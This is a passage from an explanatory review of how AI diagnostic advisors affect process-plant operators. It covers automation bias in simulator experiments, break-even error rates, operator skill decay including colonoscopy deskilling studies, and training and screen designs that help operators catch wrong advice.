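Checking the advice may be harder in a real plant than it was in the Berlin experiment, where the readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. If a frozen sensor causes the wrong advice, an operator who checks that sensor will see a value that agrees with the advisor. To catch the error, the operator needs a second instrument or someone in the field.

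### Working without the advisor again

In the last block, everyone worked without help. The three groups that had used an advisor had not lost their ability to find faults after two hours with it. They diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster, probably because of practice.

The results differed for manual control, which Manzey and colleagues measured by how long the oxygen level stayed out of range during a fault. Participants whose advisor had left the actions to them improved considerably between the first block and the last, while those whose advisor had carried out the actions got slightly worse. The researchers call the evidence weak, and the difference became significant when they combined the two groups that had carried out the actions themselves. But that result makes sense, because the third group had missed three blocks of practice at the controls.

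How well people performed when they returned to manual control therefore depended on which part of the job the software had taken over. Two hours is far too short to show the effects of years of use.

### How often an advisor can be wrong and still help

Misleading 43% of people sounds disastrous, but the advisor was wrong on only one fault in 19. An average participant would have made this many mistakes over all 19 faults:

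| | On 18 faults with right advice | On the fault with wrong advice | Total | Total if the last fault counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an advisor | About 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| Without | 1.62 | 0.07 | 1.69 | 2.3 |

If all mistakes are equally serious, the advisor was clearly worth having, even though it misled many people. But if a mistake on the fault where its advice was wrong is ten times as serious as the others, people would have done better without it.

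The break-even point is the error rate at which the advisor's benefit and harm are equal. When the advice was right, it raised correct diagnoses from 91% to about 100%, a gain of 9 points. When it was wrong, it lowered them from 92.9% to 57.1%, a loss of 35.7 points. If q is the share of faults on which the advisor is wrong, the two balance when:

9 × (1 − q) = 35.7 × q

This gives q = 9 ÷ 44.7, or about 20%. If wrong advice on a fault does ten times as much harm, the loss becomes 357 points and q falls to 9 ÷ 366, or about 2.5%. For a plant with 50 upsets a year, the first limit allows ten wrong diagnoses a year and the second just over one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong diagnoses is below 2.5%, the plant would need about 120 upsets without one, which would take more than two years.

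These limits are rough. With only 42 people, the true share who follow wrong advice could be from about 29% to 58%. That uncertainty alone puts the first break-even point between 15% and 29%. The calculation also ignores the time that advice saves, which would count in the advisor's favour.

A bigger problem is the assumption that people check advice just as carefully no matter how often the advisor is wrong. People whose advisor was wrong on one fault in five would soon notice and become more careful, so each error would do less harm and the true limit might be higher than 20%. An advisor that was wrong on one fault in 1,000 would give people little reason to check, so each error might mislead more than 43% of them. The calculation is therefore least reliable for the very accurate advisors that plants want to buy.

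The limit also depends on how good the operators already are, so an advisor that helps newcomers could make a veteran crew perform worse. If a crew correctly diagnoses 98% of faults unaided, right advice can add only 2 points. With the same loss from wrong advice, the break-even point falls to about 5%, or to 0.6% if that loss is ten times as harmful.

The main language model in Alhazmi's chemical-plant tests failed to settle on the right diagnosis in 17 of 39 runs (44%), more than twice the 20% limit. Those disturbances may have been harder than the students' nine known faults, so operators working alone might also have done worse and had more to gain from advice. A plant should therefore test the advisor and its own operators on the same upsets and use the results in the formula.

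### Problems the advisor doesn't mention

A wrong diagnosis gives the operator something to check, but when the advisor misses a problem, its screen looks the same as when nothing is wrong, and the operator may make an omission error. The Berlin experiment couldn't measure such errors because a separate alarm announced every fault.

An experiment in simulated air traffic control did measure it. The 192 participants had to find aircraft that were going to fly too close to each other. Some had software that highlighted the risky pairs but left the participants to separate them. Others had software that separated the aircraft for them, and some had both. The software failed once for each participant.

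The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting alone than with automatic separation alone. If only the separation failed, people who had both noticed the failure about 24 seconds sooner than those with separation alone, and the share who missed it was 8 points lower. But that share was 15 points higher than with separation alone if the highlighting failed too. The participants had apparently relied on the highlighting to choose where to look.

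Operators who come to expect an advisor's warning ten minutes before an upset may look at the trends less often, and so be more likely to miss an upset the advisor doesn't forecast. The ordinary DCS alarm would still catch many of these upsets, unless it depends on the same faulty sensor as the advisor. A plant that removes alarms because the advisor usually warns earlier loses that protection.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

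Many researchers believe that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine work but makes failures worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. If they are right, plant managers should think hard before letting an advisor go beyond diagnosing faults to recommending actions or carrying them out.

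Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that some of them published in 2014. For each experiment, it ranked the versions of the software by degree of automation and by people's performance, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means always with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for working by hand after the automation broke down. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation rose.

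The pattern looked much stronger in experiments that compared software that only analysed the situation with software that also chose an action. The correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and the researchers suggested that the step from analysis to choice was the critical one. But this figure comes from only two experiments, both on the simulated life-support plant. In one, the Berlin experiment, only the advisor that carried out the actions did harm, and the one that just listed them did not. The other compared an advisor that named the fault with one that also acted, so it can't show which step caused the harm. The evidence against letting software carry out actions is therefore stronger than the evidence against letting it recommend them.

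A breakdown also differs from wrong advice because operators know they are on their own when the software stops, but get no such signal when its advice is wrong. The few experiments that tested wrong advice had mixed results on whether it does more harm when the advisor recommends an action as well as a diagnosis. The pilots lost more accuracy when the advisor also recommended a response to the ice than when it only identified the kind of ice. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from a military command task, but their own three advisors misled people about equally often.

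Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to applying the meta-analysis to real plants. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four show little of the predicted pattern. Air traffic controllers, for example, did neither better nor worse with more automation. This seriously weakens the case for the lumberjack effect. However, their table lists only routine performance for the pilots and omits the accuracy they lost when the advice was wrong, so at least one experiment with professionals did find what the theory predicts.

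In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews used software that guided them through procedures, at four settings from manual to highly automated. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure. Their slides on the same experiment, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), include one result that does fit the trade-off theory. Crews said they had more difficulty staying involved as automation increased.

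Wickens and colleagues' best objection is that the software never gave the crews wrong advice in this experiment. The fault was in the plant, where a relief valve stuck open and stopped the automated procedure from continuing. Software that works properly during a plant fault should help people deal with it, so a good result is little evidence of what happens when the software is wrong. In their 2018 comparison with the other experiments, Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves listed the task result under routine performance.

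Wickens and colleagues also question how the study measured situation awareness. The crews rated how important various readings were, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion and added data from two more scenarios. They still found no effect on performance, which weakens the objection about the small sample but not the one about what failed.

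Their other simulator evidence is also limited. In the 2018 slides, they describe an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did no harm when something failed. Judging from its statistics, the experiment had only about six participants, and they describe these participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

Manzey and colleagues discuss another experiment that complicates the simple version of the theory. On an earlier version of the life-support plant, people whose software acted by itself unless they vetoed it were better at working by hand after a breakdown than people whose software only recommended actions. The group with the veto had spent longer checking the software's diagnoses. But the veto gave them a fixed period to check, so the extra time may have mattered more than the degree of automation.

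Neither side has shown what licensed operators do when a highly automated advisor is wrong. A plant can't assume that its crews will behave like students, nor can it conclude from the nuclear experiment that wrong advice won't mislead them. If it plans to let an advisor act, it should include wrong advice in simulator runs at both the current and proposed degrees of automation.

### Ignoring good advice

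Operators can also rely on an advisor too little. In the Berlin experiment this hardly happened, since the groups with an advisor got nearly every fault right when the advice was right. But that advisor had never given a false warning, and its advice always came with a real alarm.

The forecasting advisor in the earlier example gave 570 warnings a year, of which only 45 were real. If four crews share the shifts equally, each crew sees about 12 warnings a month. If real warnings arrive at random among the false ones, a crew will see no real warnings in more than a third of months. After such a month, operators can reasonably conclude from their own experience that the advisor is useless.

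Operators who ignore warnings because most are false could be making an expensive mistake. Suppose checking a warning costs $100 of an operator's time, and catching an upset early saves $20,000. If 8% of warnings are real, each check saves $1,600 on average, so operators should check every warning unless doing so distracts them from a more urgent problem.

Ignoring a warning can do more harm than ignoring a diagnosis. A student who disregarded the Berlin advisor's diagnosis still knew that something was wrong, and could expect to be right about 91% of the time. An operator who ignores a forecast may not look at the plant until the ordinary alarm sounds, and so lose the ten minutes of warning.

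A single mistake can also damage trust for some time. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one early failure. At a plant with 50 upsets a year shared among four crews, each crew would take more than a year and a half to see 20 upsets. Some people distrust advice before it has ever failed, as one of MYCIN's early reviewers did.

A plant can detect under-use only by calculating the acceptance rate for right advice separately from the rate for wrong advice, as was done in the simulator trial.

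### Newer AI and experienced operators

The Berlin advisor was a simple program that displayed a short diagnosis. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) leaves open whether the effects found with older automation persist, grow or change with generative AI, which produces text and other material on request. According to the commentary, the older experiments involved trained operators and narrow tasks, while nearly a billion people now use generative AI, mostly without training.

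This gap is smaller for a panel operator, who has trained on the unit and uses the advisor for a limited set of problems. But much of the older evidence comes from students who had trained for a few hours, so it wasn't a close match for experienced operators either. Experience should help operators notice when a reading doesn't fit. They will also have seen the advisor be right many more times, and the Berlin results suggest that people can keep making checks out of habit after they have stopped paying attention.

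The pattern of errors may matter as much as their number. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", because they can do some hard tasks well and still fail at easier ones. People usually expect a colleague who can diagnose a flooding column to recognise a failed pump. An operator who expects the same of a language model may check its advice carefully on difficult faults and hardly at all on simple ones, where it could also be wrong.

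A language model can also give a persuasive explanation with its advice, whereas the Berlin participants had only a diagnosis to compare with the readings. If the advisor at the nitrogen tank adds that "the low flow confirms a valve failure", it gives the operator a reason to stop looking, although low flow fits a failed supply just as well. It would help to check a reading that differs between the two faults, such as the pressure in the supply line.

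## How operators lose skill, or never gain it

An operator who can diagnose a fault alone has a chance of noticing when the advisor is wrong. Years of using the advisor may weaken that ability, and someone who learns the job with it may never develop that ability. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, set out the reasoning behind this worry in *Ironies of Automation*.

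### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when something abnormal happens.

Taking over requires manual control and diagnosis, skills that people keep only through practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and swung around the target. Without practice, operators lose their feel for how far to move a control and when, so someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a swinging pressure comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge more easily the more they use it, and they build knowledge of the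 process only by acting on it and seeing the result.

Automation takes away operators' practice at running the plant, but they still have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need operators to step in, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

She also describes a short-term loss that is easy to confuse with fading skill. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who hasn't been following the process lacks that feel, however skilled they are, but can regain it in less than an hour, while a lost skill takes much longer to recover.

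### How much of it applies to an advisor

An operator with an advisor still works the controls. At the nitrogen tank, the operator switches the valve to manual and sets the flow, and so practices these actions as much as before. In the Berlin experiment, too, manual control got worse only in the group whose advisor carried out the actions.

Operators who follow an advisor get less practice at diagnosis. Bainbridge objected that people who follow computer advice get no practice in being "intelligent". She also expected them to react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves. In the formaldehyde-plant trial, advice sped up reactions, at least among beginners, but that doesn't address her objection about practice.

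Builders' choice of what to copy adds to the problem. Advisors work best on upsets that recur often and give quick feedback, which are also the ones operators learn most from. Suppose a plant has 50 upsets a year, shared among four crews, and the advisor diagnoses 45 of them first. Each crew would then diagnose about one upset a year on its own, down from 12 or 13. Crews that check the advisor's diagnoses carefully still get some practice, but confirming a suggested cause is easier than finding one among dozens of possibilities.

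The argument is weakest in assuming that practice on common upsets prepares people for rare ones. Bainbridge reasons that operators can invent a response to an unfamiliar situation only if they understand how the process behaves. This is convincing for a fault such as a blocked pipe, because an operator who has often traced the cause of a low nitrogen flow knows which readings should move together. It is less convincing for a power failure during a fire on the next unit, because operators never had much practice at that, so an advisor can't reduce their practice by much.

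### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 papers. Average performance hardly changed immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed. This suggests that skill at diagnosis, a mental task that demands accuracy, is especially likely to fade without practice.

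*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) provides the closest laboratory evidence for process control. In the study, 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They trained for two hours, then started the plant four times without help. Two weeks later, they started it again without the manual. In between, one group had no practice, one practised for half an hour after the first week, and two had different refreshers.

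Each of the three experiments used a different start-up procedure. The table shows results just after training and two weeks later. It gives mistakes as a share of all the mistakes a student could make.

| Start-up procedure | Gas produced, no practice | Mistakes, no practice | Mistakes, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 337 → 83 litres | 11% → 53% | 20% → 26% |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 396 → 19 litres | 25% → 67% | 13% → 35% |
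| Two sequences at once | 490 → 44 litres | 27% → 64% | 24% → 35% |

Frank and Kluge's figures exaggerate the fall in production because they compare each student's best of four attempts after training with a single attempt two weeks later. The best of four is partly luck. If a student's attempts vary around an average of 300 litres with a standard deviation of 60, the best of four will average about 362. A later attempt at 300 would then look like a 17% loss, although the student had lost no skill. Luck on this scale can't explain falls of 75% to 95%.

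Comparing the groups two weeks after training is fairer, because everyone's result then came from one attempt. Students who had practised made far fewer mistakes than those who had not. With all the refreshers combined, the benefit was statistically significant in two of the three experiments.

Panel operators are unlikely to forget this quickly, because they have years of experience and can consult the written procedure. The results apply best to start-ups, which are also long, ordered and rare. They apply less to diagnosis, where the operator has no fixed sequence to remember.

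A veteran's old training may still help them relearn a skill that has faded. A review by MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, describes an experiment with 538 students in which those with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to get back to their former level. In a second experiment, 465 students learned to keep a marker on a target. After two years without practice, those who had trained for eight hours did no better than those who had trained for one. Thorough training may therefore make a skill quicker to recover without keeping it ready for immediate use, which is what an operator needs in an upset, when there is no time for several attempts.

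### When automation does the work

In those experiments people stopped doing the task, whereas panel operators with automation stay at their screens. The closest test of their situation used advanced process control, software that runs above the ordinary controllers and keeps adjusting many of their setpoints. In Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), the consultant Dave Strobhar describes an experiment by James Henry at Lamar University in Texas. Engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a debutanizer, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids, and then spent different lengths of time with the advanced control switched on.

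After one week, the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks without needing to intervene, their accuracy had dropped from about 60% to 30%. It stayed at 30% for students who went three to six weeks without intervening. Strobhar expects working operators to score higher but to show the same pattern.

That is possible, but the interview doesn't say how many students took part or how Henry measured accuracy. Strobhar also founded the industry research centre that commissioned the work. Three weeks of training is too little to show how a veteran's skill would fade. The result is probably a worst case for an advisor, because the students could leave the column alone for weeks, while an operator with an advisor still acts in every upset.

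Experienced operators may show something similar. A columnist for Control Global writes that when advanced control went offline at one site, a few people noticed that staff had become less skilled at running the crude tower, the large column that first separates crude oil. This is an anecdote, but it concerns real operators on a real unit.

Better evidence on experienced professionals comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered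 more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

The researchers had no scores for these pilots from before they began using automation, so they couldn't show that it caused the difficulties. Still, the pattern is consistent with the meta-analysis, and recognising a failed instrument is very close to a panel operator's job. The results suggest that plant managers could be reassured by how well their operators still handle the controls, and not notice that the operators have got worse at diagnosis.

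### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence on AI advice comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI works as an advisor, marking suspicious spots on the screen and leaving the doctor to decide what to do about them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5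 percentage points, and the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But every centre introduced the AI, so the study had no comparison group without it. The number of eligible examinations also rose, from 795 before to 1,382 after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, said this extra workload could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

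The reason for the rise partly weakens Osmani's objection. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. The study's figures exclude the screening examinations that stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than those figures did. But waiting-list patients may differ from earlier patients in ways that adjusting for age and sex doesn't capture.

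Much of the fall also came from doctors who had started with high detection rates. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. An unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck and tends to fall on its own.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before it was introduced. This could be because the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or because the patients had changed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

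A separate trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining, of at least 5 millimetres.

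| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies may not conflict. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Given a starting rate of 28.3%, the true rate afterwards could be from about 23% to 31%. In Poland the adjusted ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A true ratio of 0.8 would fit both studies, and would mean a real loss, but a smaller one than the Polish estimate.

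Timing could also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once the AI is gone. That seems plausible, because doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have looked less carefully instead. Operators whose advisor fails in the middle of a shift would be in a similar position to the Polish doctors, because they would have been relying on it the day before.

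The results for the less experienced Norwegians are harder to interpret. This group had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline.

The colonoscopy studies are most relevant to advisors that give early warnings, because finding an adenoma means noticing something small in a moving picture, which resembles spotting the first sign of an upset in a trend. The studies don't test whether people can still work out a cause or choose a remedy. Even in medicine, there is little evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI only in the Polish study.

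### Learning the job with the answer on the screen

A newcomer who trains with the advisor always on has no earlier skill to recover. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The Control Global columnist similarly describes younger operators who had never known their unit without advanced control.

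Experiments with students show that the kind of help matters. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) covers both positive and negative results. In one study it describes, Bastani and colleagues gave school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students solved more problems with it but did worse than a control group when they later worked alone.

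That experiment involved nearly a thousand students in Turkey. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the later exam than students who never had one. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers. That group improved even more in practice and avoided most of the drop in exam scores.

Other studies in the survey also suggest that learners do better when they have to produce something themselves. Students who wrote essays with a language model had trouble recalling what they had just written. But among students who practised on AI-written questions, retention was 89%, compared with 73% among those who didn't. An advisor that gives a newcomer the diagnosis straight away resembles the chatbot that gave answers. It could instead ask the newcomer for a diagnosis first.

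Some evidence from professional training suggests that advisors can teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors' independent work and reported better results from those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily produce this result. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

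In a control room, unlike a mathematics class, the plant keeps giving feedback. Even when the advisor chooses the action, a newcomer can learn from seeing the pressure recover. But if the advice is nearly always right, the newcomer rarely sees how the column responds to a wrong or late action. Someone who has never seen the level keep falling after the outlet valve was closed may be more likely to make that mistake when the advisor recommends it.

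Newcomers also need a different test from veterans. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people regularly with the AI off and calculating how fast their scores change:

drift = (later score − earlier score) ÷ time between tests

A veteran who diagnoses 80% of simulated faults in January and 74% in July has a drift of −1 percentage point a month. A newcomer who goes from 40% to 55% over the same period has a drift of +2.5, but is still falling behind if earlier trainees went from 40% to 70% in their first six months. A plant should therefore compare veterans with their own past scores and newcomers with people who trained before the plant had the advisor.

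These scores are noisy. For an operator whose true rate is 80%, a test of 20 faults has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 6-point drop in one person means little. If 20 operators each take such a test twice, the standard error of the change in their average is about 3 points, and a 6-point drop is probably real.

### When the experts have left

A plant can also lose its experts without any individual losing skill. Suppose it has 20 panel operators who all learned the job before the advisor arrived. Two retire each year, and their replacements learn with the advisor on. After five years, half the operators have never worked without it, and after ten years that is true of all of them. The plant's results may stay good because the advisor still contains what Mara and her colleagues knew when the builders interviewed them.

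Lost skill becomes a problem when the plant changes. If engineers replace the condenser on Mara's column, heavy rain may no longer overcool it, and someone has to notice that the advice to slow the fans is out of date. The plant also needs experts to teach newcomers, judge new versions of the advisor in a blinded test, and supply the right answers when it gets something wrong. Strobhar writes in *Tasks to Activities* that operators of the future will have to be able to say "I don't think this is a good idea". They can do that only if they have some basis for their own opinion.

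Retraining the advisor on recent records could hide the problem. As operators follow its recommendations more often, the records contain more of the advisor's own choices. If it wrongly recommends closing the outlet valve and crews comply, the next version will be trained to copy that mistake as expert practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a similar cycle in AI agents, where training on the judgements of weakened overseers would reinforce poor oversight. If the records marked which actions followed a recommendation, the builder could exclude those actions from retraining.

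This part of the case for concern has the least evidence. Mitchell and colleagues argue from other people's studies, and the reports from plants are anecdotes. None of the studies described here followed panel operators for years after their plant installed an advisor, so how fast operators lose skill in a real control room remains unknown.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Plants don't need to preserve every skill. Strobhar says that some batch plants, which make products in separate lots, have automation so complex that their owners accept that nobody could run them by hand. If the automation fails, production stops. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Practice at running such a process by hand may not be worthwhile.

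An advisor's benefits can also outweigh the loss of skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI improved detection for doctors at every skill level. Strobhar warns about advanced process control, but he also thinks it could help make up for retirements because it performs like an experienced operator on every shift.

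Lost skill would do the most damage when the advisor is unavailable. In an invented example, a plant has 50 upsets a year. Operators handle 85% of them correctly alone and 95% with the advisor, so the advisor prevents about five failures a year. After some years, the operators' unaided rate falls to 70%. If the advisor is unavailable for 1% of upsets, operators face one upset without it every two years. The lost skill then causes one extra failure about every 13 years, far fewer than the advisor prevents.

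Wrong advice is a bigger problem than outages. Suppose the advisor is wrong in four upsets a year. Operators used to catch two of these errors, but with less skill they catch only one. The plant has one extra failure a year, about 13 times as many as outages cause. The advisor is still worth having in this example, but most of the harm from lost skill occurs while the advisor is running normally.

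The estimate for outages also assumes that they happen at random. But a power failure or network fault can upset the plant and disable the advisor at once, so operators may have to handle the hardest upsets without it.

To tell which of these situations it is in, a plant needs to know how well its operators diagnosed faults before the advisor arrived. It should therefore test them unaided before switching the advisor on, because it can't measure that baseline later.

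## Training and design that keep operators able to disagree

A baseline test can show whether a plant's operators are losing skill, but it doesn't give them practice or help them catch wrong advice. Several changes to training and to the advisor's screen can do one or both. Each change takes time and can stop working without anyone noticing, so the plant also needs a way to check that it still works.

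### Let trainees see the advisor fail

A warning is the simplest measure, but many people in both Berlin experiments followed wrong advice even though they had been warned. Seeing the advisor make an error works better. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the version of the advisor that carries out a repair once the user approves. Each session ended with a wrong diagnosis, after either 5 or 20 right ones. For half of the students, the advisor had also been wrong about the first fault. The table shows how many students followed the last diagnosis.

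| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen no earlier error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Had seen one earlier error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early error cut the number of people misled by about three-quarters. The evidence is fairly weak, because a gap this wide would appear by chance in 2% to 5% of such experiments, depending on the statistical test. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

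Students who had seen an early error opened 97% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and didn't take significantly longer. They kept checking even as their trust in the advisor recovered. This is encouraging because the goal is for operators to trust a good advisor and still check its diagnoses.

What operators learn from one kind of advisor failure doesn't carry over to another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students on an earlier version of the same plant and had to exclude one. During training, the advisor failed to report two of the ten faults for about half the students and handled all ten correctly for the rest. In the test that followed, the advisor missed two more faults and then misdiagnosed the last fault.

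When the advisor first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the problem before it became critical, compared with 18% of those who had seen the advisor miss faults in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned from one real miss what the second group had learned in training, and it is much better for a plant if operators experience that first miss in a simulator.

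But 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with similar rates in both groups. Practice with missed faults had made students watch the plant more closely in quiet periods, but not check diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses better but watched no more closely in quiet periods.

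Trainees therefore need to see every way the advisor can fail. At the nitrogen tank, an instructor could cut off the main supply, let the advisor wrongly diagnose a fault in the control valve, and leave the trainee to discover that the valve is wide open. A second exercise could use a fault that isn't on the advisor's list, and a third could use a frozen sensor. All three fit into a two-hour session. The training needs repeating if operators start opening fewer readings before they act, or if they catch the errors they practised but miss new ones. The longest sessions in the Berlin experiment lasted two hours, so the effect could well wear off over months.

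### Ask for the operator's diagnosis first

An operator who sees "control valve failed" on the screen will tend to look for readings that fit. An operator who names a cause before seeing the advice has something to compare it with and gets a little practice at diagnosis. Many experiments on AI advice also have people answer first. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

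Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) ran two online experiments, with 90 people each, for *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars, saw what an AI recommended, and could then change their minds. One group saw only charts of the planned flight. A second group first saw the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and a third also had to answer questions about them.

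In the second experiment, the AI was wrong 40% of the time. People with the background information were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with its wrong recommendations, but even the best-informed group agreed with about 40% of them. The extra information also made the task more demanding.

These results support showing operators the state of the plant before the advice. They don't show that asking operators for their own decision first helps, because every participant decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI also failed only in certain weather, and participants without the background information couldn't see what the weather was. The equivalent at Mara's column would be an advisor that goes wrong in heavy rain, used by an operator who doesn't know it is raining.

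Asking operators for their own diagnosis before showing the advisor's is still worth trying, because it gives newcomers practice they would otherwise miss and might take only 15 seconds. When the advisor has a diagnosis, the screen can list the plausible causes along with "something else" and "don't know", and show the advice after the operator clicks one. The ordinary alarms should appear as usual while the question is open. If the tank could reach a limit within two minutes, the screen should skip the question, and operators should always be able to skip it themselves.

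Operators who have stopped taking the question seriously will click "don't know" most of the time or answer within a second or two. A less obvious problem is that an operator may answer carefully but then drop that answer whenever the advisor disagrees, even when the operator is right.

### Show evidence that could contradict the advice

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the American nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out that people use "transparent" in two opposite senses. Automation can be transparent because it shows people what it is doing and why, or because it is so unobtrusive that they hardly notice it. The second kind can work very well, as with the stability control that stops a car from skidding.

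Failing to tell operators what software does can be disastrous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual and training because it assumed they would never have to deal with it. On two flights the sensor failed, the pilots fought a system they couldn't understand, and both aircraft crashed. Plant software that replaces a sensor reading with its own estimate, without marking the change on the screen, creates a similar danger.

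Showing operators everything doesn't solve the problem either. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a framework from American military research, the most prominent one for displays that show people how automation is working. More information sometimes improved performance, but its effects on workload and situation awareness were weak or inconsistent. They also cite a 2009 experiment in a nuclear control-room simulator as evidence that such displays can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the approach promising for automation of individual components but urged caution about software that acts more like an independent agent. An advisor that diagnoses a whole unit is closer to such an agent.

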